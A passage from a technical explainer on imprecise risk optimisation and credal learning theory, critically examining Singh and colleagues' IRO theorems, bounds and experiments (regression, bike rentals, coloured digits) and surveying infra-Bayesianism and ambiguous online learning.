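The search in item 3 requires measuring how each sampled λ changes when Q changes. The code draws a uniform random number and converts it into a λ with the inverse of Q's cumulative distribution function. It then changes each parameter of Q by one millionth and records how far λ moves.

Unlike a uniform Q, the rule in its ideal form gives the same step whether caution is measured by λ or by the cap, because the shortest average depends on which gradients are available, not on how the engineer labels them. The restriction to Beta distributions removes this advantage, because a Beta distribution over λ generally doesn't correspond to one over the cap.

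### When Q can make a difference

Singh and colleagues also show that the choice of Q often shouldn't matter. Suppose again that the class contains an F* that is best at every λ. Any other F scores at least as high as F* at each level, and so at least as high on average. If F minimises the average, the two averages are equal. The difference between their scores is never negative and averages to zero, so it is zero wherever Q puts probability. Any Q that covers the whole range therefore leads to the best model at every level. Strictly, this holds for almost every λ, as Lazareva and Tarakanov state in their version, but it holds for every λ if the network changes continuously with λ. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga had already proved something similar for networks of unlimited capacity.

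So an adaptive Q can help only by changing how a network of limited capacity compromises between levels, or by improving the optimisation.

In the extreme case of limited capacity, a network ignores λ and can learn only f or g. Under a uniform Q, the learner picks g because its average score is lower, at 0.30 compared with about 0.45 for f. A Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 20 also covers the whole range, but it puts 96% of its probability below λ = 0.15. Under that distribution f scores about 0.275, so the learner picks f. Both models are Pareto optimal because each is better than the other at some levels of λ.

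IRO doesn't resolve this. Switching between f and g in either direction would make some levels worse, so a learner who allows only Pareto improvements keeps whichever model the training reaches first. *Multiple-gradient descent* has the same problem, and *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that it can end at any point of the Pareto set, with no explicit control over which one. Singh and colleagues prove that a learner who makes only Pareto improvements adds no preference of their own during training. But the finished network still makes one particular compromise, which depends on the random starting weights instead of on a Q that the engineer could report.

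Newer evidence on the optimisation comes from Lazareva and Tarakanov, who trained a network for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, with λ standing for the weights of four loss terms. Drawing these weights from a log-uniform distribution instead of a uniform one made the error about 14 times larger. Conflict between the objectives is unlikely to explain this, since one solution satisfies all four terms. With uniform sampling, changing λ altered the trained network's predictions by only about 0.19% of the solution's size. The shape of Q can therefore matter a great deal when training time is limited. But they compared two fixed distributions, and the uniform one gave the smaller error, so the experiment gives no reason to expect an adaptive Q to do better.

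### Limits of the improvement theorem

Singh and colleagues' main theorem on IRO is that a suitably sized step against the shortest averaged gradient always makes a Pareto improvement. The argument about lengths above supports this as long as the shortest average isn't zero. If it is zero, the algorithm stops at a *Pareto stationary* point.

Sener and Koltun point out that every Pareto optimal point is stationary, but a stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) compares this to an ordinary local minimum, where no small step helps although a better solution exists further away. The shape of neural network losses allows this. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues argue that whenever a network isn't Pareto optimal, some small step improves it. Their proof takes a better network that may be far away and treats it as if it were close. If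 the claim were true, gradient descent on a single objective could never get stuck in a local minimum. The improvement theorem doesn't need this claim, but the conclusion that IRO ends at a Pareto optimal network does.

When the network has plenty of capacity, training can stop while one objective could still improve. Suppose separate parameters serve the average case and the worst case, and the average-case objective has already reached its minimum. Its gradient is (0, 0), and the worst-case gradient is (0, 2). The shortest weighted average of the two gradients puts all its weight on the average case and has length zero, so training stops. Equal weights would give (0, 1), which would improve the worst case without affecting the average case.

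The rule slows down long before that point. As long as both objectives have positive weight, a step along the shortest average lowers them at the same rate. If the average-case score starts 0.05 above its minimum and the worst-case score 0.20 above, very small steps bring the average case to its minimum and leave the worst case 0.15 above. With a fixed uniform Q, both would reach their minimum in a simple problem like this. So the adaptive rule can stop too early in the situation where any fixed Q with full coverage finds the best model at every level. Sampling noise and the restriction to Beta distributions, which can't put all their probability on one level, probably keep the real algorithm from following this path exactly.

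It is also unclear why every step should be a Pareto improvement, since the doctor never uses the half-trained networks. If one objective rises on the fourth step and falls again by the thousandth, no operator is worse off.

The code doesn't meet a condition of the theorem, which adds to these doubts. The proof compares the shortest average with mixtures of Q and each individual level, so it needs a family of distributions that contains these mixtures, and the Beta family used in the code doesn't. A Beta distribution can have one peak, or two peaks at 0 and 1, but it can't concentrate on both λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75. In the two-gradient example, suppose every available distribution gives the average case a weight of at least 45%. The shortest available average is then (0.8, 0.55), and a step against it raises the worst-case objective by 0.25η.

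The theorem also assumes that the scores are smooth functions of the weights. CVaR isn't smooth when two hospitals have equal risks, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which hospital has the higher risk. Model g, with a risk of 0.30 everywhere, is at such a point. Minimising the worst case often leads to these points, since lowering the highest risk tends to raise others until they are equal.

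### The excess-risk bound

Singh and colleagues also give a guarantee for the operator. Suppose the learner draws m levels from a fixed Q, has n cases from each hospital, and finds the F that minimises the average score on these. With probability at least 1 − δ, its score at the operator's λ exceeds the best possible score by at most

2M · ( √[ log(6/η_δ) / (2n) ] + √[ log(6/η_δ) / (2m(1 − q)(1 − qᵐ)) ] )

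Here M is the largest possible loss, and η_δ = (δ − qᵐ)/(1 − qᵐ), which is close to δ when m is large. q lies between 0 and 1 and is nearer to 1 when Q rarely produces levels close to the operator's. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), so sampling more levels appears to tighten it in the same way as collecting more patients.

With losses between 0 and 1, δ = 0.05, q = 0.9 and 10,000 patients per hospital, the term for the patients is about 0.03. The term for the levels is about 0.98 with 100 sampled levels, which makes the bound useless. With 10,000 sampled levels, it falls to about 0.10.

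The bound assumes a linear aggregation rule, but the method uses CVaR, which isn't linear. The proof needs linearity to show that scores computed from samples are right on average. Suppose two hospitals both have a true risk of 0.30, and each estimate is independently 0.25 or 0.35 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 0.35 three times out of four, so its mean is 0.325, although the true worst risk is 0.30. The proof looks repairable. If every hospital's estimated risk is within 0.01 of its true value, the estimated CVaR is too, so bounding the error for each hospital would also bound the error in the score.

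A more serious gap is that the IRO bound has no term for the size of the model class, although the earlier bound for ordinary learning grows with the number of candidate models. The proof needs a limit that holds for all models at once, but it uses one that holds for a single model fixed in advance. A network that memorises its training cases can have zero training loss and still do badly on new patients, so the bound can't hold as printed for every class.

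The proof also does not adequately handle levels of λ between the sampled ones. If the learner samples λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, a network of unlimited capacity could return the best models at those levels and nonsense at 0.2, and still minimise the training objective. Ruling this out requires some assumption of smoothness in λ. The proof instead assumes that when λ is drawn at random, a certain pair of scores has a probability density over the plane. But λ is a single number, so as it goes from 0 to 1 the pair normally traces a curve, which has zero area and therefore cannot support such a density.

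Brault and colleagues do assume smoothness. They use a *kernel* method, which gives similar predictions for similar inputs and similar settings. They space the m settings evenly instead of drawing them at random, and the error from using finitely many settings falls roughly like log(m)/m, faster than m^(−1/2). About √n settings are enough for n patients, so 10,000 patients need about 100. Their guarantee is weaker in another way, since it covers the average over all settings, not the particular one a doctor picks.

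Even a repaired version of the IRO bound wouldn't show that IRO is better than these older methods. The bound applies to a Q that stays fixed during training, as in infinite task learning, and doesn't cover IRO's adaptive choice of Q.

### Computing cost

Singh and colleagues say that choosing Q adds computation of order m, where m is the number of sampled levels. The error in the averaged gradient shrinks only with the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many samples. They suggest that evenly spaced samples, as in infinite task learning, might do better.

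The search for Q can add to this, because each time Q changes, the sampled levels move and the learner has to compute their gradients again. With five rounds of search over 10 levels and another 10 levels for the update, one step takes 60 gradients, compared with one for an ordinary model. The search also requires second derivatives to work out how the gradients change with λ.

A learner could avoid much of this by using a fixed grid of levels. It would then compute the gradients only once per step, and Sener and Koltun's method could find the best weights from the dot products between them. The improvement theorem would also hold for the levels on the grid, without the problem of the Beta family. Sener and Koltun also have a shortcut that uses a single backward pass, the slow part of computing a gradient, for all tasks instead of one per task. It requires the tasks to share all but the final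 part of the network, so it would work only if λ entered near the output.

With a fixed Q the learner needs no search, and a few levels per step may be enough. Lazareva and Tarakanov got their best results with four. They also calculated how many models an engineer must need before training one conditional network takes less time than training each model separately. For Burgers' equation, the conditional network took 24.8 minutes to train and the best single-setting method took 7.1, so the conditional network saves time from four settings upwards. For a version of the Schrödinger equation, where a separate model takes only 0.8 minutes, the threshold is about 58 settings.

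These figures are for a uniform Q, and the search in IRO would raise them. In the hospital table, the best choice at every λ is either f or g, so two ordinary training runs would be enough if the engineer knew this in advance.

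## What did the experiments with imprecise risk optimisation find?

Singh and colleagues, who presented IRO as a spotlight poster at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested it on an artificial regression problem, bike rental data, and coloured digits with ten training domains. IRO had the lowest maximum regret in all three tests. The first two results give some support to choosing the weights over λ adaptively. The digit result is weaker than it looks, because the published figures imply an operator could do about as well with two ordinary models.

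In the first two tests, the maximum regret of an augmented hypothesis F is

max over λ of [ s_λ(F) − s_λ(f_λ) ]

where s_λ is the CVaR score at level λ and f_λ is an ordinary model trained for that level alone. If this number is low, no operator does much worse with F than with a model made for their own λ.

### Lines that slope up or down

In the artificial problem, each domain has its own straight line, Y = θX + noise. The slope θ is between 1 and 1.1 in about half of the domains and between −1.1 and −1 in the others. Singh and colleagues generated 250 training domains and 250 test domains, with 100 samples from each. They compared IRO with fixed models, which ignore the operator's λ, and with other augmented hypotheses, whose learners set the distribution over λ before training. The table gives the maximum regret, averaged over five runs, for this problem and for the bike rentals.

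| Training method | Artificial data, first comparison | Artificial data, second comparison | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, average case | 6.177 | – | 4.81 ± 0.27 |
| Fixed model, worst case | 2.010 | – | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
| Fixed model, λ drawn uniformly | 1.971 | – | – |
| Adjustable, λ from Beta(5, 5) | – | 1.79 | – |
| Adjustable, λ from Beta(5, 1) | – | 1.57 | – |
| Adjustable, λ drawn uniformly (infinite task learning) | – | 0.935 | 0.72 ± 0.13 |
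| IRO | 0.867 | 0.56 | 0.42 ± 0.08 |

The first comparison mostly shows that one fixed line can't suit every operator, which would be true whichever adjustable method it was compared with. The second is more informative, because all four methods let the operator set λ and differ only in how they spread the training effort. A bad guess about λ led to much higher regret. Beta(5, 1), for instance, puts only 3% of the effort on levels below one half, and its maximum regret was nearly three times that of IRO. The uniform distribution was a much better guess, but IRO's maximum regret was still 40% lower.

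At high λ, however, IRO had higher risk than both infinite task learning and the method with Beta(5, 1). Singh and colleagues expected this, because Beta(5, 1) explicitly gives more weight to high levels, and the uniform average in infinite task learning does so indirectly. An engineer who knew that all the operators were very cautious would therefore have had no reason to choose IRO here.

IRO's maximum regret was 0.867 in one comparison and 0.56 in the other, so the set-up must have changed between them, and figures aren't comparable across the two columns.

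The printed settings also don't fit the results. Under squared error, the usual loss for regression, a slope of about 0 is the best compromise between lines near +1 and lines near −1. It has the lowest average risk and, by symmetry, the lowest worst-case risk and CVaR at every level in between, so an operator's choice of level would make almost no difference. The average-case model should therefore have a small regret. If an uneven draw of domains gave it a slope of 0.1, its worst-case risk would be only about 0.3 above the best possible, but the published figure is 6.177. The experiment probably used unequal shares of the two kinds of line, or some other loss or scale. Muandet showed this test again in an April 2025 talk, with the same printed settings.

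### Bike rentals

The second test uses 17,379 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme. The task is to predict the number of rentals from the weather in eight domains, one for each combination of season and year. The average-case model had a maximum regret of 4.81. Training for the worst case reduced this to 0.66, and IRO reduced it to 0.42. So most of the improvement came from guarding against the worst case, which a fixed model can do, and only a small part came from letting the operator adjust the model.

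Infinite task learning, at 0.72, did no better than the fixed worst-case model. IRO's advantage over it is 0.30, about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with five runs.

At high λ, IRO also beat the model trained specifically for that λ, which was supposed to be the ideal. Singh and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding data. With records from four seasons, for example, a model trained for λ = 0.9 learns at each step only from the season with the highest risk, or about a quarter of the records. An augmented hypothesis uses the same weights for every λ, so what it learns from the other seasons at low λ also helps it at high λ.

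A simulation in the paper's appendix fits this explanation. It again used 250 training domains with 100 samples each, but now most of the slopes were close to 0 or 1. When Singh and colleagues trained a separate model for each λ, the risk profiles changed abruptly from one high level to the next. With IRO, they changed smoothly.

The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the improvement comes from the augmented hypothesis and not from the adaptive weights. Infinite task learning also shares its weights across levels, so it should benefit in the same way. The explanation also implies that the reference in the regret formula isn't the best attainable result. Wherever IRO beats the reference, its regret is negative, and the formula understates the regret of every other method at that level.

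### Coloured digits with ten training domains

The third test uses the coloured digits again, with the same 25% of labels flipped and each domain still numbered by how often the colour rule is wrong. This time the learner has ten training domains. Seven of them have numbers between 0.01 and 0.14, so the colour rule is right at least 86% of the time there. The other three are 0.58, 0.70 and 0.99, and in the last of these the rule is almost always wrong. So the learner does see reversed colours during training, unlike in the test with only domains 0.1 and 0.2. (Singh and colleagues say that they drew the ten numbers from a Beta(0.9, 1) distribution. That distribution is almost uniform and would put seven of ten domains below 0.15 only about once in 2,000 draws, so the parameters may be a misprint.)

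There are eleven test domains, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Regret is now measured across these domains instead of across λ. In each one, it is the gap between a method's accuracy and that of the best classifier for that domain alone, which in domain e is

max(75%, e, 1 − e)

because the best classifier uses shape, reversed colour or colour, whichever is most reliable there.

The table shows percentage accuracy in six of the eleven domains, but the mean covers all eleven. The last column is the largest gap, calculated from the published accuracies. GroupDRO is the worst-case method, and EQRM minimises a high quantile of the training risks.

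| Method | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Mean | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 28.3 | 59.9 | 71.7 |
| GroupDRO | 54.1 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 45.9 |
| EQRM | 67.8 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 32.2 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 31.5 |
| Infinite task learning | 96.0 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 |
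| IRO | 95.8 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 29.7 |
| Best for each domain | 100 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 80 | 100 | 83.2 | 0 |

IRO has the highest mean and the lowest maximum regret. But its λ was set to suit each test domain, while ERM, GroupDRO, EQRM and V-REx each used one fixed model in all eleven domains. Singh and colleagues describe λ = 0 as the choice for domains like the majority of the training data, and λ close to 1 for the rest.

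The λ for IRO may have been matched even more closely than this description suggests. Domain e is a mixture of domains 0.0 and 1.0, with a share e of the second, so the accuracy of any fixed model should change along a straight line from one domain to the next. IRO's accuracy falls by about 9 points per step, from 95.8% in domain 0.0 to 68.9% in domain 0.3. At the same λ it would be about 60% in domain 0.4, but the published figure is 69.4%. It seems that λ had already changed by then, although the text groups domain 0.4 with the majority. (This is only a rough check. ERM's accuracies should lie on a straight line as well, yet in domain 0.2 they are 4.5 points below it.)

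Infinite task learning also had its λ adjusted, so it is the fairest comparison with IRO in the table. IRO's mean accuracy was 3.4 points higher, mostly because of domains 0.4 to 0.7, where it led by 5 to 8 points. This gap is the best evidence in the digit test for choosing the weights over λ adaptively.

Maximum regret is a much less informative comparison because it doesn't reflect the benefit of an adjustable model. A perfect model that used only shape would be right 75% of the time in every domain, so its maximum regret would be 25. A perfect adjustable model that used colour in the low domains and shape in the others would have no regret in domain 0.0, but its maximum regret would still be 25, in domain 1.0. IRO's lead of 1.8 points over V-REx is the difference between 70.3% and 68.5% in domain 1.0, where IRO was at its cautious setting. The benefit of adjusting λ appears in the low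 domains, such as 95.8% against 72.7% in domain 0.0.

Even that benefit probably depends on how long the networks trained. Averaged over the ten training domains, the colour rule is wrong 27.7% of the time and the shape rule 25%. A perfect average-case model would therefore use shape, as a perfect worst-case model would, and λ would make no difference. But ERM relied heavily on colour, most likely because a network learns colour faster than shape and training lasted only 600 steps.

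The methods also started from different points. The fixed models trained with ERM for 400 steps, then with their own objective for 200. Singh and colleagues thought this start was unsuitable for the adjustable models because it might push them towards one particular outcome, and they reported the best result across types of start. On the coloured digits with two training domains, the choice of start alone changed V-REx's accuracy by 16 points, so a lead of 1.8 points could easily come from this difference. The published table gives no standard errors for the ten-domain test.

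Three of the printed regrets don't match the reported accuracies. The paper gives regrets of 72.7 for ERM, 46.9 for GroupDRO and 27.9 for an "oracle" trained on digits without colour, but the accuracies imply 71.7, 45.9 and 26.5. The differences are small and don't change IRO's rank among the methods.

### Two ordinary models instead

An operator who knows enough to set λ for each group of domains also knows enough to choose between two finished models. Suppose the engineer delivers one model trained with ERM and one trained with GroupDRO, and the operator uses the ERM model in domains 0.0 to 0.4 and the GroupDRO model in domains 0.5 to 1.0. The published accuracies give the following results for this pair and for ERM paired with two other methods.

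| What the operator receives | Mean accuracy | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| IRO | 74.7% | 29.7 |
| ERM and GroupDRO | 74.4% | 24.5 |
| ERM and EQRM | 75.1% | 27.9 |
| ERM and V-REx | 74.4% | 31.5 |

These comparisons are calculated from published figures, without a new experiment. ERM with GroupDRO has a maximum regret 5.2 points lower than IRO's and nearly the same mean accuracy. ERM with EQRM is slightly better than IRO on both measures. The mismatched regrets don't affect these comparisons because they come from ERM's accuracy in domain 1.0 and GroupDRO's in domain 0.0, and the operator doesn't use ERM in domain 1.0 or GroupDRO in domain 0.0.

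GroupDRO is a poor model on its own. It seems to have adapted too much to training domain 0.99 and partly learned the reversed colour rule, which is why its accuracy rises from 54.1% to 75.5% across the test domains. This becomes an advantage when ERM covers the low domains, and it explains how the pair's maximum regret is below the 25 that a perfect shape model would have.

The advantage over IRO in maximum regret depends on which method is paired with ERM, and a good partner is easy to choose after seeing the test results. With V-REx, the maximum regret is higher than IRO's. GroupDRO is at least a natural candidate, because the paper lists it as a worst-case method and ERM as the average-case one. Mean accuracy hardly depends on the partner, ranging from 74.4% to 75.1% across all three pairs.

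With the pair, the engineer has to train two models and the operator has to store both, while IRO needs one training run and one model. For a small digit classifier, the storage is trivial, and each step of IRO takes much more computing than a step of ordinary training. For a very large network, or for operators who need many levels of caution, a single adjustable model could need much less computing and storage. The pair also has no intermediate settings, though the digit test gives no evidence that those would be useful.

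Both options depend on the operator knowing which kind of domain comes next. At λ = 0, IRO relies on colour much as ERM does, and ERM's accuracy in domain 1.0 was only 28.3%. A doctor who wrongly expected familiar patients would get poor predictions from either.

### Replications and later work

A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no replication of these experiments and no later work that uses IRO, although Singh and colleagues have published their code. Muandet presented no new results with the method in his 2025 talk. The evidence for IRO itself therefore still comes from the team that proposed it.

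Others have continued to work on models with an adjustable level of caution. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that takes the CVaR level as an input. Here, CVaR is the mean over the worst share of the model's possible responses to a prompt, not over the worst domains. They compared this model with five others, each trained for one level, using the best of the five for each test. The digit test lacked this comparison.

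The single model and the menu were tested for harmful responses at four levels that neither had seen in training. The single model scored from 8.54 to 9.19 and the menu from 8.48 to 9.16, where higher is safer. The two never differed by more than 0.06, while scores varied by about 0.2 between runs. The single model had 1% more parameters than an ordinary model and took 8% longer to train, so it performed about as well as the menu in roughly a fifth of the training time. But Liu and colleagues don't cite the 2024 paper, and they draw the levels from a distribution fixed before training. Their result supports making λ an input, which infinite task learning already did, but gives no evidence about IRO's adaptive weights.

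## What can be proved about learning from several candidate distributions?

When training and future cases come from one distribution, a learner with enough data can get as close as they like to the best model in the class. The guarantees are weaker with a credal set. A learner can limit the risk under every distribution in the set, but can't count on finding the best model for the one that future cases come from without data that reflect it. Statistical learning theorists work on bounds for the risk of a finished model, while a smaller group in AI alignment theory studies guarantees for agents that learn as they act.

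### One distribution, finitely many models

Take a class of k models, at least one of which never errs under the distribution P. Learning theorists call this assumption *realisability*. The learner picks a model that makes no errors on n training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, its risk satisfies

R_P(m̂) ≤ (log k + log(1/δ)) / n

The proof is short. A model with risk above ε gets all n cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most k such models, so the probability that any of them gets every case right is at most k · e^(−εn). Setting k · e^(−εn) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With 100 models and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.76 for 10 cases and 0.076 for 100.

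### The bounds of Credal Learning Theory

Caprio and colleagues tighten this bound by counting fewer models. The bound needs to count only models whose risk under P is above ε, but P is known only to belong to a credal set K, built from earlier data sets. They therefore count every model whose risk is above ε under at least one distribution in K. As before, checking the corners of K is enough.

They prove three versions for the 0–1 loss, each of which modifies a classical bound:

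| Models | Classical bound | Change in the credal version |
|---|---|---|
| Finite class, one model perfect | (log k + log(1/δ)) / n | k becomes the number of models with risk above ε at some corner |
| Finite class, none perfect | √[ 2(log k + log(2/δ)) / n ] | k becomes the number of models whose training error is more than ε/2 away from their risk at some corner |
| Infinite class | 4 · C_P + √[ 2 log(2/δ) / n ] | C_P becomes the largest complexity at any corner |

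The first bound limits the risk itself, and the other two limit the gap to the best model in the class. C_P is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best-fitting model in the class matches random plus and minus signs. It is higher for more flexible classes.

The improvement in the first bound is small. In a simulation with 100 models and a credal set of mixtures of three normal distributions, 86 models counted as potentially harmful when n was 10, which lowered the bound from 0.760 to 0.745. When n was 100, 96 models counted, and the bound fell from 0.0760 to 0.0756. The bound depends on the logarithm of this count, so it falls substantially only if the credal set K rules out most of the models. As K grows, the count rises towards the total number of models, k, and the bound returns to the classical one.

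It is easy to miss where the n cases come from. They come from P itself, so in the hospital example the learner has already collected data at the new hospital, and the older hospitals serve only to build K. For a model trained under P but used under another distribution Q in K, Caprio and colleagues add a penalty:

R_Q(m̂) ≤ (bound on R_P(m̂)) + η

Here η is the diameter of K, the largest total variation distance between any two of its members. The probability of any event, including the event that the model errs, therefore differs by at most η between two members of K.

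The penalty η is the main drawback of a large credal set, because more data doesn't reduce it. It depends on the set and not on the model. In the hospital table, f errs with probability 0.10 at hospital A and 0.60 at hospital C, so η is at least 0.50. That penalty is realistic for f. For g, adding η to its risk of 0.30 at hospital A gives a bound of at least 0.80 at hospital C, where its actual risk is still 0.30.

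When no model is perfect, the credal bound compares the model's risk under Q with the lowest risk achievable under P. An operator at the new hospital would rather compare it with the lowest risk achievable under Q. This adds another η to the bound, because the best model for Q may have a risk up to η higher under P than under Q.

The second and third proofs also have gaps. In the second, the training sample determines which models are counted, so their number isn't fixed in advance and the simple counting argument doesn't apply. The accompanying experiment doesn't resolve this, because the bound reported for 100 cases, 0.076, is the value of the classical bound with a perfect model. The second formula would give at least 0.27 even if only one model were counted.

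In the third, the highest complexity need not be at a corner. Suppose two hospitals each have only one kind of patient, and the class contains every way of labelling the two kinds. For samples of two patients, the complexity is 0.25 at either hospital but 0.375 for an equal mixture, because the two patients then often differ in kind. Taking the largest complexity over all of K would fix this. The problem doesn't affect the classical bounds for finite classes or the penalty η.

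### Measuring the penalty

Venkatesh and colleagues make η easier to interpret by splitting it into a part for patients and a part for labels. If η_X is the largest distance between two patient populations, then

η ≤ η_X + min( average disagreement, (1 − η_X) · greatest disagreement )

where the average is over patients, for the population and pair of annotators that make it largest, and the greatest is over individual scans. Suppose the populations differ by 0.30 and radiologists disagree on at most 10% of patients in any population, though completely on some scans. Then η is between 0.30 and 0.40, and better annotation could remove at most 0.10 of it.

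With only one patient population, η equals the highest rate of disagreement between any two annotators. If two radiologists label the same 1,000 scans and differ on 80, the estimate is 0.08. That makes the penalty measurable, but only for shifts in labelling among known annotators. (A bound by Wang and Chau for imprecise labels also includes a term for the width of the credal sets.)

### What counts as a perfect model?

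In *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, Cuzzolin (2024) examines what happens to the classical proof when training and future cases may come from different members of K. The first difficulty is defining realisability in this setting.

*Credal realisability* means that some model is perfect under at least one distribution in K. This is too weak for the proof, because the training data may come from another distribution in K, and every model may make errors on them. *Uniform credal realisability* requires a perfect model for every distribution in K, possibly a different one for each, so some model always fits the training data without error.

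When K has finitely many corners, the second condition requires a single model that makes no errors on any distribution in K. K is convex, so it contains the equal mixture of the three hospitals, and a model that makes no errors on this mixture makes none at any of the hospitals.

Even if one rule is right under every candidate distribution, the learner may not find it. Suppose shape gives the right answer at every hospital, while colour is right at hospital A but wrong at hospital C. A learner that sees only hospital A can't tell which rule to use, even with a million cases. A worst-case bound that shrinks with n therefore needs more than realisability. Cuzzolin only sketches the credal theorem.

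### Data from every hospital

The learner can avoid the penalty η by collecting data at every corner of the set. Suppose there are n cases from each of d hospitals, and the learner picks the model whose highest training error at any hospital is lowest. Applying the classical argument to each hospital shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's worst risk exceeds the lowest possible worst risk by at most

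√[ 2 log(2dk/δ) / n ]

With 1,000 models, three hospitals, 10,000 cases from each and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.048, compared with 0.046 for a single hospital. The guarantee also covers every mixture of the hospitals.

However, this guarantee concerns the worst member of the set, so the learner could satisfy it by delivering g to a hospital like A, where f would do better. If the true distribution is in the set, the operator knows that the risk won't exceed the worst case, but not that the model is close to the best one available for that hospital. IRO's excess-risk bound has a similar limitation, because it applies to the score at the operator's λ, not to the risk at a particular hospital.

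### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An agent can rarely compute a hypothesis that describes the world exactly, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems that may be more complex. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) therefore uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, "Every other bit is 0" leaves the remaining bits open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a credal set, which contains every distribution that fits the description.

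The theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, began as work on AI alignment. Its agent chooses the policy (a plan for what to do after each possible observation) whose lowest expected reward across the candidate distributions is highest. If the hypothesis is true, the agent's expected reward is at least this high, whatever happens in the part the hypothesis leaves open. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) describes a practical use, in which an agent groups similar states together and leaves the details within each group open. The agent still has a guarantee for the full problem.

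Credal sets are enough to state such hypotheses, but updating them can make an agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Kosoy show this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If it lands tails, the reward is 0.5 whatever the agent says. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two.

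| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Name the side that came up | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So the agent plans to say "tails" every time. If the coin then lands heads and the agent only updates each environment on that result, either answer could earn 0 or 1. Both answers therefore have a lower expectation of 0, and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

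To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism works with pairs (λμ, b), called *a-measures*. μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight (not the preference parameter of the earlier sections), and b is an offset. The value of a reward function r is

λ · E_μ[r] + b

and the agent takes the lowest value over a set of such pairs. When an observation rules out some possibilities, λ shrinks to the probability of what remains, and the expected reward from the excluded possibilities goes into b. (The full rule then rescales the results.) Here λ is 0.5, and the offset from the tails branch is 0.50 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.50 or 0.75, and saying "heads" 1.00 or 0.25. These are the numbers in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

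The offset also solves the two-coin problem, where a bet cost 40 cents and paid $1 if the first coin landed heads. Let p be the second coin's unknown probability of heads, and suppose an agent plans to take the bet after either message. When it hears "same", taking the bet contributes 0.5(p − 0.4) dollars, and the offset for "different" is 0.5(0.6 − p) dollars. The total is 10 cents whatever p is, so the agent still takes the bet and has no reason to avoid the message.

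The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on rewards in a situation it knows did not occur. Elga would presumably object, since the argument about Sally assumes that only her present beliefs and the possible payoffs should matter.

### Predicting a set of labels

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem without probabilities or rewards. A hypothesis h assigns to each input x a set of labels that may occur. In the Python programming language, for example, the text "2=" can only be followed by another "=", whereas many symbols can follow "2==". The learner predicts a set of labels S, then sees one label y, and the prediction is correct if

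y ∈ S ⊆ h*(x)

where h* is the true hypothesis. A prediction that excludes the observed label is overconfident. One that includes a label the true hypothesis forbids is underconfident, and this second condition prevents the learner from playing safe by predicting every label.

In ordinary online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes in N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning allows exactly one more possibility, growth like √N up to logarithmic factors.

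A version of one of Kosoy's examples shows where the √N comes from. Out of an endless list of drugs, one always works, and the others sometimes work and sometimes don't. For each patient, the learner predicts either "works" or "could go either way". For the drug that always works, every "could go either way" prediction is a mistake, but the learner never finds this out, because an ordinary drug could also have worked every time. Switching to "works" too early is a mistake if an ordinary drug then fails.

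With 10,000 patients, the learner could switch once a drug has worked 100 times without failing. It would then make at most about 100 underconfident predictions for the special drug and 100 overconfident ones for the rest. Kosoy's lower bound shows that no fixed strategy can guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes in total.

These bounds hold for any sequence of inputs and labels that the true hypothesis allows. They limit the mistakes the learner actually makes, not those it would make in an imagined worst case. But they assume that the class contains the true hypothesis, that there are finitely many labels, and that every label is one the true hypothesis allows. Kosoy leaves noisy data and sets of probability distributions to future work.

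### Learning to act when hypotheses are sets

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a setting that again includes probabilities and rewards. Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the environment may choose any distribution from this set, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. A robot could use such hypotheses to describe objects with single distributions and people with sets of distributions.

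The agent's regret over T rounds is

T · (highest lower expected reward under the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward)

Low regret therefore means doing about as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis and prepared for the worst, but didn't know what the environment would actually do. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the agent with the best action in hindsight because, in some of these problems, that regret would have to grow exponentially with episode length.

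More than one hypothesis can be true, though, which makes the guarantee stronger. If an action's average reward is 0.7, the hypotheses "the average reward is at least 0.4" and "the average reward is 0.7" are both true. An agent with low regret against both will get an average reward close to 0.7. So performance under the true distribution can approach the best possible if the class contains a true hypothesis that is precise enough.

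Their general upper bound on regret is

2T · D(ε) + α + 2Tδ

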